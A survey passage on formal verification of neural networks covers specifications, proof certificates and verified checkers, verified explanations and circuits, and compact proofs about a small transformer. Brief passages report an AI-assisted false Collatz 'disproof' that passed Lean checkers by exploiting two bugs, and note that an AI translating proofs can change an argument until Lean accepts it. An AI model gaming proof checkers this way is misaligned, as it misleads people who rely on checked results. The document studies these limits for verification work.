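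Specifications for real tasks are also hard to write. Nobody can define "contains a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels, which is one reason researchers instead use small changes to pictures that people have already labelled. The sentence classifiers in the competition have a more ambitious goal. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The designers took such a question, generated paraphrases, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to accept every point in the smallest box that contains those lists.

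The winner settled all 1,080 of these queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the box may leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated, so a proof doesn't guarantee that the classifier will recognise the question in every wording. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

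Some designers use a second network to describe realistic changes to an input. In one set of 72 queries, this network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the specification requires a classifier to read all of them correctly. Several tools solved every query. The proofs cover only the images the generator produces, which may not match how people slant their digits.

Even a good specification may be hard to write in the format that verifiers accept. The competition's original format could not compare two runs of the same network, so it could not express that a larger input always gives a larger output. It also lacked sines and cosines, so people working on power grids had to build them into the network. A new version in 2026 removed many of these restrictions. Some errors cannot be caught by any specification, such as bugs in the verifier and the rounding errors of real computers,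 which many verifiers miss because they assume exact arithmetic.

### The case for guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of formal methods. It argues that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for power stations and aircraft, because they may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. It also argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide enough evidence to justify high confidence that a system is safe. The proposed guarantee combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification within that model.

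The proposed way of meeting the burden of proof requires much better verifiers than today's, though the argument about who should bear that burden does not. Current verifiers can handle only tiny changes to the input of GPT-2, and current models are far larger. A faster verifier also wouldn't account for how people react to a system that talks to them. The system's effects depend on those reactions, so a proof based on a model of the world that leaves them out could hold while the system does harm.

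The physicist Max Tegmark answers the first difficulty by proposing that the powerful network need not be what people deploy. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests using AI to write ordinary programs together with proofs that they are correct. He reported success rates of 27 percent in the language Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny, and expected them to rise soon. The approach works best where people can already specify exactly what the program should do, as with a messaging app that Tegmark and his collaborators are trying to verify. Developers turned to neural networks for spotting pedestrians because nobody could write such a specification for that task.

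## Proof certificates that a simple program can check

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the user has to trust a large, complicated program, and these programs make mistakes. For example, ACT gave ten incorrect answers in the 2026 competition.

Rounding causes some of the mistakes. Computers usually store numbers to a fixed precision, and verifiers do the same, despite the resulting errors, because it is faster. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that even the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard double precision, (10^20 + 1) − 10^20 gives 0, but (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used such errors to construct images that a network misclassifies even though a verifier had ruled that out.

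A verifier can write a certificate and give it to a much simpler program, the checker. A bug in the verifier can produce a certificate that the checker rejects, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false claim. The alternative is to prove the verifier's own code correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes this as close to infeasible for Marabou, a mature verifier from the group that built Reluplex.

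### Multipliers that expose a contradiction

Suppose we want to certify that a network's output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. We assume the opposite, y ≥ 1.5, and derive a contradiction. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), so that p + q − y = 0. The proof then splits into cases by the sign of x.

If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so x − p = 0 and q = 0. Multiply each of the equations x − p = 0 and p + q − y = 0 by 1 and add them:

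1·(x − p) + 1·(p + q − y) = x + q − y

The equations force this expression to be zero, but it can't exceed 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, because x is at most 1, q is 0 and y is at least 1.5.

If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU is off and the second is on, so p = 0 and −x − q = 0. The same multipliers give

1·(−x − q) + 1·(p + q − y) = −x + p − y

which again should be zero but can't exceed 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers (1, 1) for each case. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x, that each case puts the ReLUs in the right states, and that each total is negative. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug had produced 1 and −1 for the first case, the combination would be x − 2p − q + y. That has no upper limit, because y has none, so the checker would reject it.

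Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted it to networks as follows. List the variables as v, with lower limits l and upper limits u, and write the equations as Av = 0, with one row of A for each equation. The constraints have no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers w, one per equation, such that the coefficients c = wᵀA satisfy

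(sum of c_i·u_i over the positive c_i) + (sum of c_i·l_i over the negative c_i) < 0.

The left side is the largest value the combined equation can take within the limits. If the claim had been that the output stays below 0.9, no multipliers would have worked in the first case, because x = 1 is a real counterexample.

The linear bounds described earlier give p + q ≤ 1, so the example also has a certificate with no split. This certificate is shorter, but its checker also needs the rule that the bounding lines never fall below the graph of ReLU. Shortening a certificate often requires a more complex checker.

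Checking each leaf of the tree of cases takes little compute. The multipliers can be exact fractions, so the checker doesn't have to round. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the number of non-zero multipliers a leaf needs is limited by the number of variables, however many constraints there are. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows only linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

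### Certificates from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in 2022, and knew of no earlier network verifier that produced them. Marabou uses the simplex method, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another, so it can find the multipliers by recording what it adds. It also tightens thousands of bounds, and storing a separate proof for each would take too much memory, so it keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. It updates these lists as the bounds tighten.

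Some bounds follow from the ReLU function rather than from any equation. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou records each such bound as a lemma with the rule that justifies it, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 queries, and the certificates for those queries had 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. Another solver, cvc5, is far too slow to verify whole networks, but its arithmetic is more reliable, and it proved each of the 77 leaves in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right even though some of its proofs contained errors, and the certificates made it possible to find which leaves to check again.

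Producing the certificates added only 5.7 percent to the running time on average, but this was measured with some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods switched off. The certificates didn't cover Marabou's preprocessing before the search, so users still had to trust that step.

### Cutting out unused lemmas

Marabou records lemmas before it is clear whether the proof will need them, and often it doesn't. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove the unnecessary ones in two steps. They start from the contradiction at each leaf and work backwards, keeping the lemmas whose bounds the leaf uses, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on. They can then delete the other lemmas.

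The second step uses the slack in each contradiction. A leaf's total only has to be negative. In the example above it is −0.5, so the first case would still work if we only knew that x ≤ 1.4, because 1.4 + 0 − 1.5 is still negative. Wherever the total stays negative, the method replaces a lemma's tight bound with the looser original one, so the leaf no longer depends on that lemma. One version first tries the lemmas that affect the total least. Another starts with lemmas that depend on many others, since dropping one of those may make the others unnecessary too.

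The table gives average results for the second version. Certificate size is the number of lists of multipliers, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Task | Units in each network | Size before | Size after | Seconds to check before | Seconds to check after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 | 8 |
| Safety checks for control tasks | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,493 | 14 | 3 |
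| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 | 365 |
| Wine types | 112 | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

The certificates shrank by 37 to 82 percent, and checking time fell by about 30 to 88 percent. Verification took 7 to 20 percent longer on five of the six sets and slightly less time on the wine set. Most of the savings came from the first step. For the digit classifier, checking an untrimmed certificate took longer on average than verification, which took about 1,280 seconds.

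Large certificates can also make the verifier run out of memory. Without trimming, Marabou exceeded its 16 gigabytes on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. With only the first trimming step, it never ran out, and it proved 107 specifications instead of 82.

Even a trimmed certificate is too long for a person to want to read. The one for the robot controller, which has 32 ReLUs, needs about 8,000 lists of multipliers. The networks are also small. Isac and colleagues included every set from the competition that this version of Marabou could reasonably handle, which excluded the image classifiers with millions of weights.

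### The Pythagorean triples proof

Certificates for logic problems have grown much larger than this. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can divide the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how to turn the question into a logical formula. Each number gets a yes/no variable for its group, and each such triple gets two clauses that together prevent its three numbers from all being in the same group. The answer is no if the formula for 7,825 has no solution.

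Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed this in about two days on 800 processor cores. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, roughly 3,000 times smaller. This saves storage and download time, but anyone who wants to check the proof has to reconstruct it in full from the certificate first.

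*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check, by a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The researchers first solved the problem again, divided into a million cases, which took 508 processor-days and produced 175 terabytes of output. Translating this output into a more detailed format took another 871 processor-days and expanded it to 389 terabytes. The verified checker then ran for 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as solving the problem took, and used at most 67 megabytes of memory.

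So a more trustworthy checker made the certificate longer and the checking slower. Checking a few random cases would have been much faster, but one bad case in a million invalidates the proof, and a small sample would probably miss it unless someone first rewrote the proof in a special redundant form.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Marabou's original checker was ordinary C++ code, with rounding errors of its own. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote one with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a system that can both run a program and prove things about it. They proved the part of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. They also proved that each ReLU split covers all the possibilities and that each of Marabou's eight rules for lemmas is valid. They did not prove that the checker as a whole never accepts a bad certificate, and left that for later.

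On 90 robot-navigation queries, the original checker averaged about 0.05 seconds and the new one about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose for being easy to reason about.

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN rely on linear bounds, so they need a different kind of certificate. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a checker in Lean for such bounds. The checker recomputes each bound from the ones it depends on and compares the result with the certificate. It also confirms that the cases cover the whole input range. Checking time is proportional to the number of leaves, so the checker makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't remove the exponential growth.

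In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lawrence Paulson objects in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker has caught an error that a kernel missed. But the copy of nanoda used here was a week out of date, and its developers had already fixed the bug that the false proof needed, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected it.

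Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that a standard version of set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematics library in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. A verified checker therefore doesn't have to be slow, and the one for Marabou could probably be much faster. Users still had to trust the compiler that turned con-leche into machine code, so Breitner also made a version in another programming language, Rust. Breitner reports that the community used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November.

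Even if an exact checker accepts a certificate, it may not hold for the network people run. The certificate describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds, and may round differently on different hardware. Jia and Rinard suggest modelling the rounding in detail, or using quantized networks, which avoid the problem.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

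People still have to judge whether a certified specification is the right one. They have the same difficulty even in mathematics, where statements are much more precise.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example of a theorem stated wrongly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean with "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" has written a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A reader who knows Lean will spot the mistake in two lines. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knows of no person who claims to have checked them all carefully. About 290 of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean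 code, and for around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

A checked formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written argument it accompanies is correct. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem can still be true, but someone who reads the written proof to understand why may be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked.

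Checking a proof doesn't settle what the theorem means in practice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers, with proofs checked in Lean, on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Two US cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices of this general kind, so the result raised the question of whether they were still safe.

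The theorem describes how the attack's running time grows with n, the size of each structured block in the lattice. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and become more secure by using more blocks, so a panel of cryptographers had to work out what the theorem means for them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack currently needs vastly more computation against these standards than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The panel estimated, with help from AI models, that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. It expects the attack to improve soon, but could not say whether the improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommended continuing to adopt them, at the highest security level each application can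 support.

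## Explanations of single decisions and circuits checked by solvers

A verifier can also help produce a short explanation of why a network made a particular decision, by proving that a short list of inputs, or of network parts, is enough to determine what the network does. The proof may still be long, like Marabou's certificates, but the reader only needs the list.

### Inputs that fix a decision

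An abductive explanation of a decision is a set of input features, such as pixels or words, that guarantees the decision by itself. Let x be the input, A the set of features and ε the largest change allowed in any other feature. Then A is an explanation if

f(x′) gives the same answer as f(x) whenever x′ equals x on every feature in A and differs by at most ε on each of the others.

The set of all features always meets this condition, so the aim is to find a small set that does. An explanation is minimal if dropping any of its features would break the guarantee. It is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

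Suppose a network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and answers "yes" when 4a + 2b + 2c + d is above 3.5. All four are currently 1, so the total is 9, and each may fall as low as 0. The deletion algorithm goes through the features in some order, freeing each one along with any it has already freed, and runs the verifier each time. If the answer can't change, the feature stays free. Otherwise it becomes part of the explanation.

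1. Free a. The total can fall to 5, so the answer stays "yes" and a stays free.
2. Free b as well. The total can now fall to 3, so b goes into the explanation.
3. Free c instead, with a still free. The total can again fall to 3, so c goes in too.
4. Free d, with a still free. The total can't fall below 4, so d stays free.

The explanation is {b, c}. Finding it took four calls to the verifier, one per feature, while testing every subset would take 16. One pass is enough to make the explanation minimal, because freeing more features never restores a guarantee that has failed. For example, the guarantee failed when a and b were free, so it would also fail if a, b and d were all free.

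This explanation isn't minimum, though, because feature a alone keeps the total at 4 or more. The algorithm would have found {a} if it had tried the features in the order d, c, b, a. Guaranteeing a minimum explanation may require searching through exponentially many sets.

Testing each feature separately and freeing all that pass is also unsafe. In the example, freeing either a or b alone is safe, but freeing both can change the answer.

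### Making the search faster

VeriX, an early system of this kind for image classifiers, frees pixels one at a time. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster successor, VeriX+. It lets each pixel vary alone, computes a bound on how far the score of the predicted class could fall, and uses these bounds to start with the pixels that seem to matter least. It also tries to free half of the pixels at once, and splits a batch only when the verifier can't prove that the whole batch is safe to free. This takes only two verifier calls if no pixel matters, but about 50% more calls than going one by one if every pixel matters.

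On a convolutional network for traffic signs, these changes cut the average explanation from 569 to 356 of 1,024 pixels and the time from 1,898 to 251 seconds. On a digit classifier with only 20 ReLUs, the explanation hardly shrank, from 187 to 180 of 784 pixels, but the time fell from 92 to 28 seconds.

Wu and colleagues also explained the decisions of a small transformer that judges whether film reviews are positive. For reviews of more than 500 tokens, the explanations averaged 15 tokens and took 37 seconds, but that average excludes reviews whose explanations had 50 tokens or more. The guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.05 in the vectors that represent the other tokens, so rewriting the rest of the review could still change the decision.

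For a given order of pixels, the batches in VeriX+ don't change the explanation. But VeriX+ keeps a pixel whenever the verifier fails to reach an answer, so some of the pixels it keeps may be unnecessary. This becomes a serious problem on larger networks. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tried the standard method on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs that classifies small photographs. The method took over seven hours per image and kept 731 pixels on average. It kept all of them because the verifier ran out of time, so none had been shown to be necessary.

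Their own program, FaVeX, saves time by reusing work between calls to the verifier. Successive calls often differ by only one feature, so FaVeX can start from the previous call's case splits. It also looks for a counterexample near the input that came closest to changing the answer last time. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, this reuse cut the average time from 477 seconds with batching alone to 30 seconds.

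For larger networks, FaVeX sorts pixels into three groups: those it can prove irrelevant, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those that remain unknown. It lets the unknown pixels vary in later calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On digits, explaining the decisions of the network with 230,000 ReLUs took 74 minutes per image, averaged over three images. The explanations contained 457 of 784 pixels, of which 207 had counterexamples and 249 were unknown.

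Keeping both of these groups fixed still guarantees the decision, but the explanation may be far from minimal. Also, a counterexample found while unknown pixels vary doesn't prove that a pixel matters when the unknown pixels are fixed. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features in which the eighth is provably irrelevant under the standard method but has a counterexample once the seventh, an unknown, is allowed to vary.

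*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds once and uses them to free many features. In the four-input example, the total is 5.5 above the threshold, and freeing a, b, c or d can lower it by 4, 2, 2 or 1 respectively. FAME frees the features with the smallest reductions first, keeping the sum of the reductions within 5.5. It can free d, b and c, which together lower the total by at most 5, leaving {a} as the explanation. A classifier with ten classes has nine such limits, one for each rival class, and FAME must stay within all of them.

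In a real network, the costs come from linear bounds, which get looser as more pixels vary. FAME therefore limits how many pixels can change at once, frees the pixels it can, and recomputes the bounds. Its explanations are minimal only relative to these bounds, so a more exact verifier might remove more pixels. The averages in the table come from Boumazouza and colleagues' own runs of both systems. Their VeriX+ explanations for digits are larger than those Wu and colleagues report, so the numbers are comparable only within the table.

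| Network | Pixels kept, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX+ | Pixels kept, FAME | Seconds, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain layers | 280 | 14 | 225 | 9 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 122 | 6 |
| Traffic signs, plain layers | 313 | 56 | 333 | 5 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 7 |

Running VeriX+ on FAME's output removes some of the remaining pixels. For the convolutional digit network, this reduces the average explanation size to 114 pixels but increases the time to 34 seconds. For the plain traffic-sign network, it removes almost no pixels, and the explanations stay larger than those VeriX+ finds on its own.

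FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network with five convolutional layers, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of freeing pixels removed only about 6 of the 1,024 from the explanation. Repeated rounds removed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image. The complete procedure adds steps that should only free more pixels, but its average is 241, so the two averages may cover different images. With either average, the explanation still contains more than half of the image.

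### What a set of pixels leaves out

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) shows an explanation of a handwritten "2" that includes black background pixels as well as parts of the digit. The background pixels are included because whitening them might turn the 2 into another digit. But the explanation doesn't show how the network uses any of these pixels. A network that detects strokes and one that compares the image with a stored template could both have the same explanation.

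The explanation also depends on ε. For the digit networks in VeriX+, each pixel outside the explanation may change by only 5 percent of the brightness range, so it could still matter if it changed from black to white. Allowing larger changes makes the guarantee stronger but tends to make the explanation longer.

Wu, Li and colleagues found that VeriX+ explanations for a digit classifier averaged 177 pixels when the classifier was right and 399 when it was wrong. A long explanation could therefore be a sign that the classifier has made a mistake, even for someone who never looks at the pixels.

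A list of features inside the network comes closer to explaining how it reached a decision. Ladner and Althoff tested whether such lists stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. They retrained GPT-2's readable stand-in at layer 6 to be easier to verify, which cut the proved bound on its error by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20. Much of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21 percent of the time.

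### Circuits that provably match a network

A circuit shows more about how a network works than an explanation of a single decision does, because it identifies the parts that carry out a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs, with the rest of the network's activations set to zero or to their averages. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how to check a circuit on every input in a region. The method joins the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input. A verifier then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

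The search for a circuit works like the deletion algorithm for pixels. It removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the verifier can still prove that the circuit matches the network. On four image tasks, the paper compares this search with one that checks only samples. Only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the sampling search's circuits matched the network throughout small regions around the test inputs. All the verified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 convolutional filters instead of 16 for one set of photographs. The sampling search took less than a second, while the verified searches took between 3 and 50 minutes on average.

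The values given to the missing components matter too. Of the circuits found by setting these components to zero or to average values, 33 to 63 percent still matched when the components could take any values that arise for inputs in the region. The verified search again reached 100 percent, but its average running time was as long as 90 minutes.

Deletion is less reliable for circuits than for pixels, because removing a second component can undo the error caused by removing the first. For example, a circuit with binary inputs x₁ and x₂ might have three components that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and combine them with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of the values it combines are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with one component. A method that deletes one component at a time would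 therefore keep all three.

The paper proves that this can't happen if the circuit must match the network for every input in a region and for every combination of values the missing components could take there. Adding components then never breaks a working circuit, so trying to delete each component once leaves a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. That circuit is still not guaranteed to be the smallest one.

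Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, which doesn't need a solver. The circuit that a search finds often depends on which examples the researcher chose. Their method runs the search many times, each time deleting every example with probability p, and keeps a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. It rules out a component that is missing from more than a share τ, and leaves the others undecided. With a stated level of confidence, the decisions on the first two groups then stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

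r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. The method doesn't need to bound the network's computation, so it works on GPT-2 and large image models. On the language tasks, it removed up to 80 percent of the connections in ordinary circuits while matching or improving their accuracy. But it guarantees only stability, so a search that makes the same mistake every time would produce a circuit that is stable but wrong.

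### A transformer circuit built to be checked

*Towards Verifiable Transformers*, which put a symbolic program into a GPT-2-sized model, sets out four properties for a solver to check over a fixed list of prompts:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Changing irrelevant parts of a prompt doesn't change the answer.
- For every connection in the circuit, there is a prompt where removing that connection changes the answer.
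- The answer stays the same when each number in the circuit's final vector changes by up to ε.

The two tasks are choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and choosing a square or curly bracket to match an opening one. For a transformer with about 8,000 weights, the solver proved all four properties on 128 prompts per task. The quotation circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six. When the author retrained the model with the same design, the solver couldn't determine whether the fourth property held for either task. The cause was a step that rescales the vectors, and a version without this step passed.

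Without rescaling, the fourth property takes only simple arithmetic. A candidate's score is the final vector multiplied by a list of weights u, plus a constant. If the right answer leads a rival by m, changes of up to ε can reduce that lead by at most

ε × (sum of the absolute differences between the two candidates' weights).

The answer is therefore safe exactly when m is larger than this.

The author first tried to find circuits in the trained GPT-2-sized model. One bracket circuit was right on all the prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A search with more prompts produced a circuit that got 255 of 256 right. A later bracket circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The best quotation circuit at that stage had 17 connections and missed one prompt in 512. Both tasks call for the same simple procedure, so the difference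 between the circuits seems to come from how the model distributes the computation across its parts.

The author then built a circuit that a solver could handle. He or she replaced the query and key calculations in two attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position, then trained only those heads' weights further. One of the two heads proved unnecessary. The resulting quotation circuit has three connections, and the solver verified all four properties across 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The paper reports no such circuit for brackets at this size.

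The third property shows only that each connection matters within the circuit. With the heads chosen for replacement switched off, the full model still gets 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, so the verified circuit is not its only way to close quotations. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes a similar point about formal methods for circuits in general, which certify how a model or circuit behaves but don't identify a single true circuit.

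Running the circuit and the program on each of the 1,280 prompts is enough to check that they agree on those prompts. The solver mainly adds a guarantee for continuous changes to the final vector, but only for the same prompts. The paper also reports that the solver found a counterexample for a short artificial input outside the list.

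## Compact proofs from mechanistic interpretability: the Max-of-4 experiment

The verifiers described so far prove that a network obeys a rule throughout some range of inputs, but we can infer little from this about how often the network is right overall. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on how often small transformers correctly pick the largest of four numbers. They first reverse engineered the transformers, then used what they learned to avoid trying every input.

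Jason Gross, who led the work, told Filan in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks. These turned out to be very hard to get, and the aim shifted to using proofs to grade explanations. The quality of a plausible explanation is hard to judge directly, but a proof based on it has a length and a bound that anyone can compare. Gross also hopes that an AI system trained to explain networks would find this score hard to cheat on.

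### A general argument and a computation

The theorems all have the form

E over t drawn from D of [f(M(t))] ≥ b,

where M is the network, t is an input, f scores the network's answer and b is the bound. In this experiment, D gives equal weight to all 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The average score is the accuracy, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

Each proof consists of a program, C, and a written argument, Q. C takes the weights of any network with this design and returns a number. Q proves that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. Anyone who accepts Q can get a lower bound on a particular network's accuracy by running C on its weights. Gonthier's treatment of the reducible arrangements has the same structure.

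Q is short and the same for every network, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of floating-point operations C performs. They count only the work of checking a proof, not the time people spend studying the network and finding the proof.

Two proofs require no understanding of the network. One is that its accuracy is at least zero, which we know without running it. The other is the brute-force proof, where we run the network on every sequence and get the exact accuracy. We could also run it on only half of the sequences and prove a lower bound of up to 50 percent. An explanation is useful here if it gives a better bound than this for the same amount of computation.

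Q is about real numbers, but C runs on a computer that rounds. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but they leave that for later. Their bounds therefore have the same gap as those of verifiers that ignore rounding.

### How the transformer finds the largest number

The network has one attention head, no ReLUs and 8,320 weights. Its tokens are the integers from 0 to 63, each represented by a vector of 32 numbers. At the last position of the sequence, the network scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. Each copy trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of the total, and the copies average 99.92 percent accuracy over all sequences.

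Because there are no ReLUs, one can multiply the weight matrices together into a few tables that describe the whole network. Three of these have 64 × 64 entries:

- Attend(q, t) is the attention score that the last token, q, gives to a token t. Researchers call this part the QK circuit, after the query and the key.
- Copy(t, a) is what full attention to token t would add to the score of answer a. This is the OV circuit, after the output and the value.
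- Direct(q, a) is what the last token adds to the score of answer a without going through attention.

For a sequence t1, t2, t3, t4, the score of answer a is

w1·Copy(t1, a) + w2·Copy(t2, a) + w3·Copy(t3, a) + w4·Copy(t4, a) + Direct(t4, a),

where each weight wi is e^Attend(t4, ti) divided by the sum of these exponentials for all four tokens. Two smaller tables add the effects of position, which hardly matter. Setting the one for attention to zero moved the average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

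The rows of the attention table are nearly identical, so it makes little difference which token comes last. Along each row, the entries rise by about 1.24 from one number to the next, so each number gets about e^1.24 = 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the two largest numbers in a sequence are 40 and 39 and the others are much smaller, 40 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 39 gets about 23 percent. If the second largest is 37 instead, 40 gets about 98 percent.

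In the copying table, the largest entry in the row for t is usually the one for the answer t, and it exceeds the others by about 22 on average. Attending to 40 therefore mostly raises the score for 40. With these average figures, the score for 40 exceeds the score for 39 by about 12 even in the close case. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01 percent of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

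The networks attend most to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues worked this out by examining one network, then confirmed it with summary statistics for all 151.

### The cubic proof

The brute-force proof takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. That is about a minute of computing, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

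The next proof avoids most of this work by looking at only three tokens at a time. A wrong answer's lead is its score minus the right answer's score, and we want it to be negative. The attention head's contribution to this lead is a weighted average with one term for each token in the sequence. The average can't exceed its largest term, but using that term as the bound would allow for the possibility that the network gives the largest number no attention, and the proved accuracy would then be zero.

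A better argument uses the fact that the attention weights depend on the tokens. Take a sequence made up of the largest number, two smaller numbers x and y, and some last token. Suppose the largest number and the last token together have an attention weight of 8, before dividing by the total, and give the wrong answer an average lead of −10. Suppose x has weight 1 and lead 5, and y has weight 2 and lead 8. We can compare the mixed sequence with two others, in which x or y appears twice:

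- with x twice: (−80 + 5 + 5) / (8 + 1 + 1) = −7
- with y twice: (−80 + 16 + 16) / (8 + 2 + 2) = −4
- with x and y: (−80 + 5 + 16) / (8 + 1 + 2) = −5.4

The numerator for the mixed sequence, −59, is the average of the other two numerators, −70 and −48. Its denominator, 11, is the average of 10 and 12, so the result must lie between −7 and −4. For any weights and leads, the mixed sequence's result lies between the other two, so if the network gets both repeated sequences right, it also gets the mixed one right. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity. Because of it, they only need to test "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last token and at most one other number.

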